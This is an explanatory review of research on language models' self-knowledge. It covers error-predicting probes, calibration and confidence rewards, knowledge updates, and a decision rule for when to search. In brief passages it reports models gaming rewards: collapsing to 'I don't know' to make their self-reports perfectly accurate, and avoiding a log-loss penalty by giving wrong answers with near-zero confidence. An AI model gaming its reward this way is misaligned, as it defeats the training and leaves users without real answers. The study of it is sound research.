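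Ordinary trivia and research questions are a fairer test of memory, and on these the probes were still useful but scored well below 0.96. Sun and colleagues applied the same probe to six standard question sets without retraining it, and its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80 for the one model they tried. A new probe trained on half of each set scored 0.64 to 0.84. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84.

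*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) tested a different kind of prediction on longer tasks and got lower scores. It used a probe on sparse autoencoder features to predict whether an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in repeated steps, needed a tool for its next step. The probe was right on 75.3% of steps with GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% with Gemma 3 27B, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 51%.

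Tatsat and Shater took their labels from the next action that the dataset listed as correct, not from the model's own failures. Some steps need a tool whatever the model remembers, as when a user wanted upcoming stock market listings. The features that best predicted tool use related to numbers and to legal or formal language, so the probe may have recognized the kind of request more than any gap in memory. Probes on the raw activations did better on the same data, but Tatsat and Shater preferred sparse features because a person can inspect them when investigating an error.

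### Does a probe read knowledge or difficulty?

If a model is good at geography and bad at film history, a probe can do well just by recognizing the subject. It can also use the form of the question, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly. Neither requires information about the model's memory of the particular fact.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such clues predict whether a model will answer correctly. They used a small text encoder, about 350 times smaller than Llama-3-8B, to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its general meaning. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers alone whether Llama would answer the question correctly. Without access to Llama's activations, the classifier achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on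 six sets of questions.

The highest figure was for ParaRel, where Llama was mostly right on some subjects and mostly wrong on others. The researchers then split ParaRel so that the training and test questions covered different subjects.

| What predicts whether Llama is right | AUROC, same subjects | AUROC, different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A small encoder that sees only the question | 0.83 | 0.58 |
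| A probe on Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's confidence in the first token of a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

When the probe could no longer rely on the subject, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.70, losing about half of its advantage over chance. But it still beat the encoder, and by a wider margin than before, which suggests that the activations hold some information about Llama itself. The exact amount is uncertain because Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from the probe's, which assumes that the two kinds of information are additive. A better encoder might also extract more from the question, leaving less to attribute to the model.

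The model's confidence in the first token of its answer was the most robust signal. Because this confidence is a single number, it can contain little information about the question's subject, which leaves fewer shortcuts to learn.

Xia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different comparison. They predicted each model's failures from how often the other five models failed on the same word. These predictions beat every probe, although they used nothing from inside the model being predicted. Much of what makes a word hard for one model evidently makes it hard for the others too.

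Sun and colleagues have some evidence that their probe does more than separate hard tasks from easy ones. Within a single difficulty level, its AUROC never fell below 0.83. They also trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a setting where both probes led to about 0.46 tool calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the second. That difference is small, and the original probe had trained on more examples. Each difficulty level also mixes 15 kinds of task, so a probe could succeed within a level by learning which kinds the model usually fails. The researchers say they have not ruled out surface clues to difficulty.

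Probes probably pick up both the model's own knowledge and features of the question, with the model's knowledge contributing less than the headline scores suggest. This may not matter to a company that wants to cut its search bill, as long as its users keep asking the same sorts of question. It matters when the questions change, or when the model doesn't know one answer in an otherwise easy subject. A more direct test would be to teach a model one new fact and see whether the probe's output changes for the same question.

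### Facts a model stores but can't recall

All these tests depend on labels that divide questions into those a model can answer and those it can't. That division is uncertain, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test. They fail to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answer directly, and 11% to 12% when they can think first. The test for storage gives the model the surrounding text, which might help it guess. Other evidence that models store facts they fail to recall doesn't have this weakness.

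Xia and colleagues looked for something like a tip-of-the-tongue state in language models. In one case, they asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When they added that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" all 20 times.

Given the first letter, models produced 62% of all the English words they had failed to produce in 21 attempts. Twenty more attempts without the letter recovered only 11%, and a wrong letter recovered 5%. The model may not strictly be retrieving the word, since it could be searching the words it knows for one that fits both the definition and the letter. The hint also seems to work only for vocabulary, as the same kind of hint recovered only 2% of 300 facts of other kinds.

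Two studies from 2026 got further on facts with reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. The models earned a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve by learning the test answers.

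Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30% to 46%. To see which facts the training had made the models able to recall, the researchers took questions the original models had got wrong and sampled 128 answers to each from those models. Training fixed about 52% of the errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and 6% to 13% where it had never appeared.

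Some of those last repairs could come from better guessing. But a right answer that doesn't appear in 128 tries may still have a probability of up to about 2% on each try, so its absence doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. When the researchers drew 256 answers from the original models, those answers usually included the facts that the trained models gave on the first try. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly moved existing knowledge from the bottom of the model's list of likely answers to the top.

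The most useful training questions were those whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full improvement, because a few correct answers turned up during the many attempts in training and the reward made them more common. However, the models did not meaningfully improve on SimpleQA, a set of especially obscure questions, where they began at about 4% to 5%.

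In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA in a similar way but let it reason before answering. They also tested the original model with reasoning switched off, and with "think step-by-step" added to the prompt.

| How GPT-OSS-20B answered | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 45.2% | 24.6% |
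| With reasoning | 60.1% | 30.7% |
| With reasoning and "think step-by-step" | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| With reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 34.9% |

The first three rows show one model with the same weights. Roughly one TriviaQA question in six changes from "can't answer" to "can answer" depending on the prompt and whether the model reasons. Ma and Hewitt found no clear improvement in the reasoning after training. In many of the cases they read, the trained model reached the right answer sooner.

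The knowledge boundary, the division between questions a model can answer from memory and those it can't, therefore depends on how someone asks and how long the model may think. If a probe's labels come from one quick attempt, it will mark questions as needing a search both when the model never stored the fact and when it could have recalled the fact with more thought. Search can help in both cases, but thinking longer might have used fewer resources in the second. The labels also go out of date when the model is trained further. A probe fitted to Llama before Yang and colleagues trained it would have learned from many failures that no longer occur in the trained model.

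## Training a model to say whether it knows

A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to say "yes", "I don't know" or "70%" so that people can judge whether to rely on an answer. Ordinary training often works against this, because the usual scoring rules reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this rule, however unsure the model is. Of two otherwise identical models, the one that guesses when unsure gets a higher score than the one that declines.

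A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a falsehood. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

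The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above $k/(k+1)$, the same threshold that Koriat and Goldsmith set for their students. A test designer can also start from the confidence $t$ that an answer should need and work out the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

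Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, which the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. When the threshold is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check for it by changing the threshold and seeing whether the model's error rate changes to match.

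A penalty sets how sure a model should be before it answers, but it doesn't help the model judge how likely it is to be right. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study lost money on deceptive questions even though they knew the stakes, because their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones would have the same problem.

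### Early training to decline

Many chatbots go through preference training, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

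R-Tuning, a method from 2024, fine-tunes a model to answer the questions it seems able to answer and decline the rest. Park and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model. Average precision, the method's own measure of success, rose from 15% to 93%. But when they asked the model separately whether it knew each answer, its type-2 d′ had fallen from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning it now said "yes" slightly more often on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

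The model's accuracy had also halved, from 43% to 21%. Its reports of whether it knew the answer matched the outcome 78% of the time, slightly less than the 79% it would have matched by reporting "no" for every question. The training may have mostly made the model more likely to say "no".

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence with every answer and rewarded it for both. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is a point for being right, minus the Brier penalty for that one answer:

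$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The honest figure earns the most, and a little algebra shows that it always does. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

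$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model should state its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to replace a good answer with one it can be sure is wrong.

Other rewards can encourage that swap. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, and a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer doesn't always fix this. The log loss, another proper scoring rule, has no upper limit on its penalty, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. In the example above, an honest 60% would average −0.07 under the log loss, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score zero.

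Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the useful ones. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed how uncertain it was and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a reward only for right answers, one point each.

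| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The new reward almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written discussion of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while leaving out the discussion raised the ECE of the model trained with the new reward only from 0.03 to 0.09.

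Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved less. The ordinarily trained model gave the words of its answers probabilities that were far too high, but their average still had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated confidence. HotpotQA also supplies paragraphs to read, so a model can do well on it by detecting that one it needs is missing, which has little to do with judging its own memory.

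Damani and colleagues then tried the model on six other sets of questions, including trivia and mathematics. Its average ECE there was 0.21, which is still a large error but much lower than the original model's 0.40 and the ordinarily trained model's 0.46. When asked some of the new questions more than once, the model gave different answers whose confidence levels added up to more than 100%.

### Asking the same thing twice

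Park and colleagues wanted to train discrimination directly, with a method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). It uses their pair of separate questions, one for the answer and one for whether the model knows it, and the reward depends on both replies:

| | Says "yes, I know" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model earns one point for a right answer and another if its report of whether it knows the answer matches the outcome. Reporting "no" always earns one point in total, while "yes" earns two if the answer is right and none if it is wrong. "Yes" therefore has the higher expected score when the model has a better than even chance of being right.

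The point for a right answer stops the model from making its reports accurate by failing every question. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question and "no" to every question about its knowledge, which made its reports perfectly accurate but the model useless. Under the full reward, a model that replies "no" earns the same point whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

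They confirmed that both parts of the reward matter on Qwen2.5 1.5B, which started with a d′ of 0.20 and an accuracy of 43%. Rewarding only right answers raised d′ slightly, to 0.24. Rewarding only the match, with gentler training to avoid the total collapse, raised d′ to 0.65 but lowered accuracy to 36%. The full reward raised d′ to 0.93 and barely changed accuracy, which ended at 42%.

Most training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect an output. Park and colleagues argue that gradients suit this reward poorly because it depends on two outputs from separate conversations. They used evolution strategies instead, which need only a score for the model as a whole. The program makes 32 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to every weight in each one. Every copy answers both kinds of question about 256 trivia items and receives a score. The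 program then moves the original model's weights towards the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{a}{32}\left(s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2 + \dots + s_{32} n_{32}\right)$$

Here $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$ are the full sets of weights before and after a round, $n_1$ to $n_{32}$ are the noise in each copy, $s_1$ to $s_{32}$ are the copies' scores relative to one another, and $a$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this 750 times.

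| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69% | 76% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 47% | 56% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 54% | 56% |

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said it knew the answer to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, according to Park and colleagues' figures. Its reports were much more informative after training, when it said it knew the answer to about 71% of the questions it got right, but still to about 31% of those it got wrong.

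The small model's d′ of 1.02 was slightly above GPT 5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95, and well above Gemini 3 Flash's 0.68. Its lead over GPT 5.2 doesn't show that it is better in general at recognising what it knows, because it had been trained on the same kind of trivia question. GPT 5.2 also got 85% of the questions right, so its few errors were probably on different and less typical questions.

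The rise in the 3B model's accuracy is also odd. The model started out less accurate than the 1.5B model, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge was limiting its accuracy.

Evolution strategies were helpful but not essential. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, raised d′ to 0.70 in the 1.5B model and 0.87 in the 3B model. It took about four times as much computing as ESMA in the 1.5B model, and it didn't improve the 3B model's accuracy.

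Park and colleagues ran several checks on whether the models had learned something general. One used a single prompt that asked for an answer or "I don't know", a format that never appeared in training. In 78% of cases, up from 60%, the 3B model's choice to answer or decline matched whether it could answer. For the 7B model, the figure rose only from 60% to 67%.

The improvement also carried over to other sets of trivia questions, but the models' readiness to say "yes" didn't always suit the new questions. On Natural Questions, the 3B model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with d′ rising from 0.34 to 0.84. Yet its reports matched the outcome less often than before (62%, down from 83%), because it said "yes" too often on a harder test, where it got only 23% of the questions right after training.

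After training with ESMA only in English, the 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 on questions in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. This is weak evidence of a general skill, because the model got only 2% to 8% of these questions right. In Chinese, its reports of whether it knew the answer were correct just 8% of the time, so it must have said "yes" to nearly every question.

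The most interesting check used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events that a model can't have read about before. Park and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on half of the questions and their answers, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52% and left its d′ at 0.20. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia, and the model's d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65, although it had never been trained to say whether it knew any of them. PPO and GRPO, the two forms of reinforcement learning they tried, failed this test because they made the model forget the invented facts.

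### When the facts change and the judgment doesn't

Developers often update a model after its main training, and an update can change which questions it can answer. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model's judgment of what it can answer changes to match. The term "feeling of knowing" comes from psychology, but the paper uses it only for a measurable behaviour. The researchers ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

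They began by looking for the part of the model that produces this judgment. They scrambled the activations for the subject of a question, which disrupted the judgment, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought it back. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the model had the strongest effect. Other researchers had previously traced the recall of facts to layers about one-third of the way through.

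Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgment is a separate step from recall. It may be, but the signal's late location is only modest support, because a model answering any yes-or-no question has to turn what it has computed into an answer near the end. The late signal also appeared whether or not the judgment was correct.

A second comparison supported the same conclusion. Training Qwen2.5-7B on facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training it to judge its knowledge mostly changed its late ones. Park and colleagues found no such pattern in ESMA. A tenth of the weight changes produced about three-quarters of the gain in the 1.5B model, but those changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

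Next, Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia questions and answers, then tested them on questions that weren't in the training data. They also trained each updated model to judge whether it could answer a question.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
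| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Training on facts raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. Most of the drops were small, and AUROC was already low in the two smallest models. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which gained 12 points of accuracy but fell almost to chance at judging what it knew. Training the models afterwards to judge what they knew raised every model's AUROC above its starting value and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

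The direction of the errors varied between models. After the update, Qwen2.5-3B said it couldn't answer 86% of the questions it would have got right, up from 68%. Qwen2.5-32B instead said it could answer 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. A developer therefore can't correct for an update by making every model more cautious.

Fu and colleagues then designed a three-stage update to ensure that the model's judgment of what it knows matched what it actually knows. They tried it mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, updating the model with 5,000 trivia questions and testing it on 1,000 others.

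The researchers first teach the model facts in a way that disturbs it as little as possible. The model writes its own replies, and a program replaces only the wrong part. If the model writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the program changes the name to Jane Austen and trains the model on that name alone. As the model learns, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training.

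They then train a separate set of added weights to predict whether the model could answer each question at each checkpoint. The right prediction for a question might be "no" at an early checkpoint and "yes" at a later one, so memorizing which questions are hard is not enough.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to write out its reasoning, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. On a question it should be able to answer, a right answer earns 2 points and declining loses 1. On a question it shouldn't be able to answer, a good explanation earns half a point and a wrong answer loses 2.

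| Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the update | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.69 |
| After ordinary training on the facts | 54.6% | 0.52 |
| After training on corrected replies | 67.9% | 0.60 |
| With judgment training across checkpoints | 69.9% | 0.77 |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 69.2% | 0.81 |

Judgment training across checkpoints had the largest effect. Gentler teaching preserved accuracy, but the AUROC was still below the original model's. The result for ordinary training is probably too pessimistic, since three other runs with different settings averaged an AUROC of 0.63.

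The finished model still said it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong, down from 68%. Its AUROC was 0.81, no better than that of the original model trained with EliCal, an existing method for training honesty. The new method's advantage is that it works after an update. When Fu and colleagues applied a lightly trained version of EliCal to the model that had learned from corrected replies, the AUROC was 0.62.

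A model's judgment of whether it knows an answer can become less reliable as the model learns new facts, unless that judgment is retrained too. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts in turn. When they trained the judgment only after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. By the third batch, the model classified 75% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer, up from 46%. When they retrained the judgment after each batch, its AUROC stayed at 0.80 and that share fell to 20%.

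The mismatch appears even when facts are added without ordinary training. Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, which edits facts directly into the weights, to insert 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 4% to 64%, while AUROC on them fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

The method's one clear failure was on two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, whose AUROC was exactly 0.50 after judgment training. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn answers without learning to tell which of its answers are right. But even a model that had learned only which subjects are hard should have beaten chance. Seo and colleagues' small text encoder beat chance without any access to the model it was judging. A score of exactly 0.50 looks more like training that didn't work at all, perhaps because the models gave the same reply to every question.

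### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

Like a probe, a trained model could do well on many of these tests just by learning which questions are generally hard. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard, without gaining any self-knowledge.

Some of the results fit this simpler explanation. The six models in the ESMA table had d′ values from 0.04 to 0.90 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after training. They might all have learned the same clues about which trivia questions are hard, though a limit in the training method could produce the same pattern.

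Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to read the ordinarily trained model's answers and predict which were right. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model that stated its own confidence. On mathematics the classifier did better, with 0.78 against 0.67. So a separate classifier can judge answers about as well as the model that wrote them, at least on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the model that stated its own confidence did better, with 0.68 against 0.58. The classifier started as a copy of the same base model, so it shared much of the knowledge it was judging.

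Park and colleagues used invented facts so that the model could not recognize them from its original training. But the model had been through the taught questions ten times. Its 52% accuracy after learning half of the answers suggests that the test mixed taught and untaught questions. If so, the model could have done well by recognizing wording it had seen before. People do much the same when they try to recall the answer to 24 × 36 because the numbers look familiar. A fairer test would make the untaught questions just as familiar, perhaps by showing them to the model without their answers.

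Fu and colleagues' judgment training is harder to explain by question difficulty alone, because the correct judgment about a question can change as the model learns. But AUROC compares different questions at one moment, so it can be high even if a question's score doesn't rise when the model learns the answer. Testing for that rise would be more convincing.

One experiment examined what influences the trained judgment, using 1,149 questions that the model got wrong on all 16 attempts, so there was no knowledge to detect. The model's average score for "yes, I can answer" was 0.41 when its wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. However, only 31 questions were in the second group, and the overall correlation between consistency and score was weak (0.24).

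This looks much like Koriat's account of people, in which wrong letters raised confidence just as right ones did. The model's judgment seems to depend partly on how strongly an answer comes to mind, which depends on the model as well as the question. But a wrong answer can also come to mind strongly. Fu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on the model before training, so they can't say whether training created this tendency or only preserved it.

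They also added short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average score for "yes, I can answer" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

The questions were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the changes. Unrelated words made the model far less confident but no less accurate. False sentences on the right subject made it most confident, when it was least accurate.

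## When looking something up is worth its cost, and how models choose

A model that can judge its own memory still needs a policy for using that judgment. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments could only answer a question or skip it. A model with a search engine can also look the answer up, and this changes how sure it should be before it relies on memory.

### A rule for when to search

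Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $w$ points (the penalty that earlier formulas called $k$), and declining earns nothing. A search costs $c$ points whatever it finds. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's memory is right, and $s$ the chance that its answer is right after a search. Answering from memory then earns, on average,

$$p - w(1-p) = (1+w)p - w$$

Searching first replaces $p$ with $s$ and subtracts the cost:

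$$(1+w)s - w - c$$

Memory is the better choice when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

$$p > s - \frac{c}{1+w}$$

Without search, the model should answer on the same condition as Koriat and Goldsmith's students:

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Suppose searching leads to a right answer 90% of the time ($s = 0.9$), each search deducts 0.1 points ($c = 0.1$) and a wrong answer deducts three points ($w = 3$). A model that can search should then answer from memory only when its remembered answer has more than an 87.5% chance of being right. If it can't search, the threshold is 75%.

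| Chance that memory is right | Answer from memory | Search first | Decline | Best with search | Best without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Answer | Answer |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Search | Answer |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | Search | Decline |

At 80% confidence, the model should search if it has the tool and answer if it doesn't. At 50%, it should search if it can and decline otherwise. A developer therefore needs different confidence thresholds for answering with and without search.

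A larger penalty for wrong answers doesn't always make searching the better choice. With $w = 9$, searching averages −0.1 points, because one answer in ten is still wrong after a search and each error now loses nine points. The model should answer from memory if it is more than 90% sure and otherwise decline, even though it has a search engine. This assumes that it answers after a search regardless of what it finds. If it can recognise a failed search and decline, searching is worth more than the formula suggests.

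When search is free, the threshold is $s$. If search is also at least as good as memory on every question, $p$ can't exceed $s$, so the best policy is to search every time, which requires no self-knowledge.

To see how much self-knowledge helps in a less extreme case, suppose memory is 95% reliable on half of the questions and 50% reliable on the rest, and the penalty is still three points. The table compares the best average scores of a model that can tell which questions it knows well and a model that can't.

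| | Can't tell | Can tell | Value of telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 (declines everything) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Search costs 0.1 and is right 90% of the time | 0.50 (searches everything) | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Search is free and right 95% of the time | 0.80 (searches everything) | 0.80 | 0 |

The better and cheaper search is, the less a model benefits from being able to tell which of its remembered facts are reliable. A developer who tests a model only with good search available could easily miss that it does this poorly.

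*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a similar rule. It has no penalty for a wrong answer, and a search multiplies the reward by a discount $\gamma$ instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so the model should search when $s\gamma \geq p$. If $s$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.9, the model should search when $p$ is at most 81%.

A threshold like this is useful only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the confidence that Ding and colleagues got by asking their model had an expected calibration error of 0.618. A correction fitted on separate questions cut the error to 0.029. Like other kinds of rescaling, this correction improves calibration but does little to improve discrimination between right and wrong answers.

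### What a search costs and what it adds

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) puts the price of web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, or about one cent each. In tests rerun in August 2026, four commercial models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, first without search and then with the option of up to two searches. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%. GPT-5's improvement cost at most two cents per question in search fees, or about 13 cents for each extra right answer. That is cheap for many uses, even before counting the harm a wrong answer might do.

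But $s$ can vary for the same model depending on how it searches. On 288 questions about facts that had changed since training, GPT-5 got 71% right with its built-in search and 91% right when a separate program fetched results from Google.

Kale's results also give a rough check on how well models choose when to search. If a model searches when its memory is weak, the answers it gives without searching should be very accurate. GPT-5 mini got 94% right when it chose not to search, but only 52% on the full set with search turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 79% right when it didn't search, about the same as the 78% it got right after one search. GPT-5 mini was evidently much better at picking out the questions it could answer without help.

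### When search helps and when it hurts

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how much search improved each answer. They ran seven models without search, with a required search on every question, and with the model free to choose. In their terms, a model needs a tool when its answer without the tool falls below a set standard, and the tool has positive utility when it improves the answer. Search may not improve an answer even when the model needs help, so predicting need is not enough to decide whether to search.

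In the main task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Choosing for itself (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
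| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither varied its choice by question. GPT-5.5 looked up about a third of the names and scored no better than if it had never searched.

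A model that has to choose in advance can't be expected to match the last column, which Wu and colleagues call an upper bound. The column uses the higher of the two answers' scores, so it benefits from any luck in how the answers were written or marked.

These results also show that search can be worse than memory. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 names well without help, and compulsory searching lowered its score on 48 of them. Asked about "Sky Blue", it correctly described the colour from memory, but after a search it wrote mostly about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and only 58% of its claims were correct. On a different set of 314 short factual questions, GPT-5.5 got 65% right without search and 57% right when it had to search every time. The search tool returned only short snippets from up to five pages, and answers had a limit of 512 tokens, so a better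 tool and more room to reason might have reversed that result.

GPT-OSS-120B's choices about when to search were better than chance but far from reliable. In a repeat of the main task with Perplexity's search engine, searching would have improved 173 of its 500 answers. It searched in 79 of those cases (46%) and in 65 of the other 327 (20%).

Models also managed a limited budget badly. Wu and colleagues told them the price of each search, the total budget, and the number of questions and searches so far. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they routinely overspent, even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left. When the models had to work out that number themselves, none kept to the budget.

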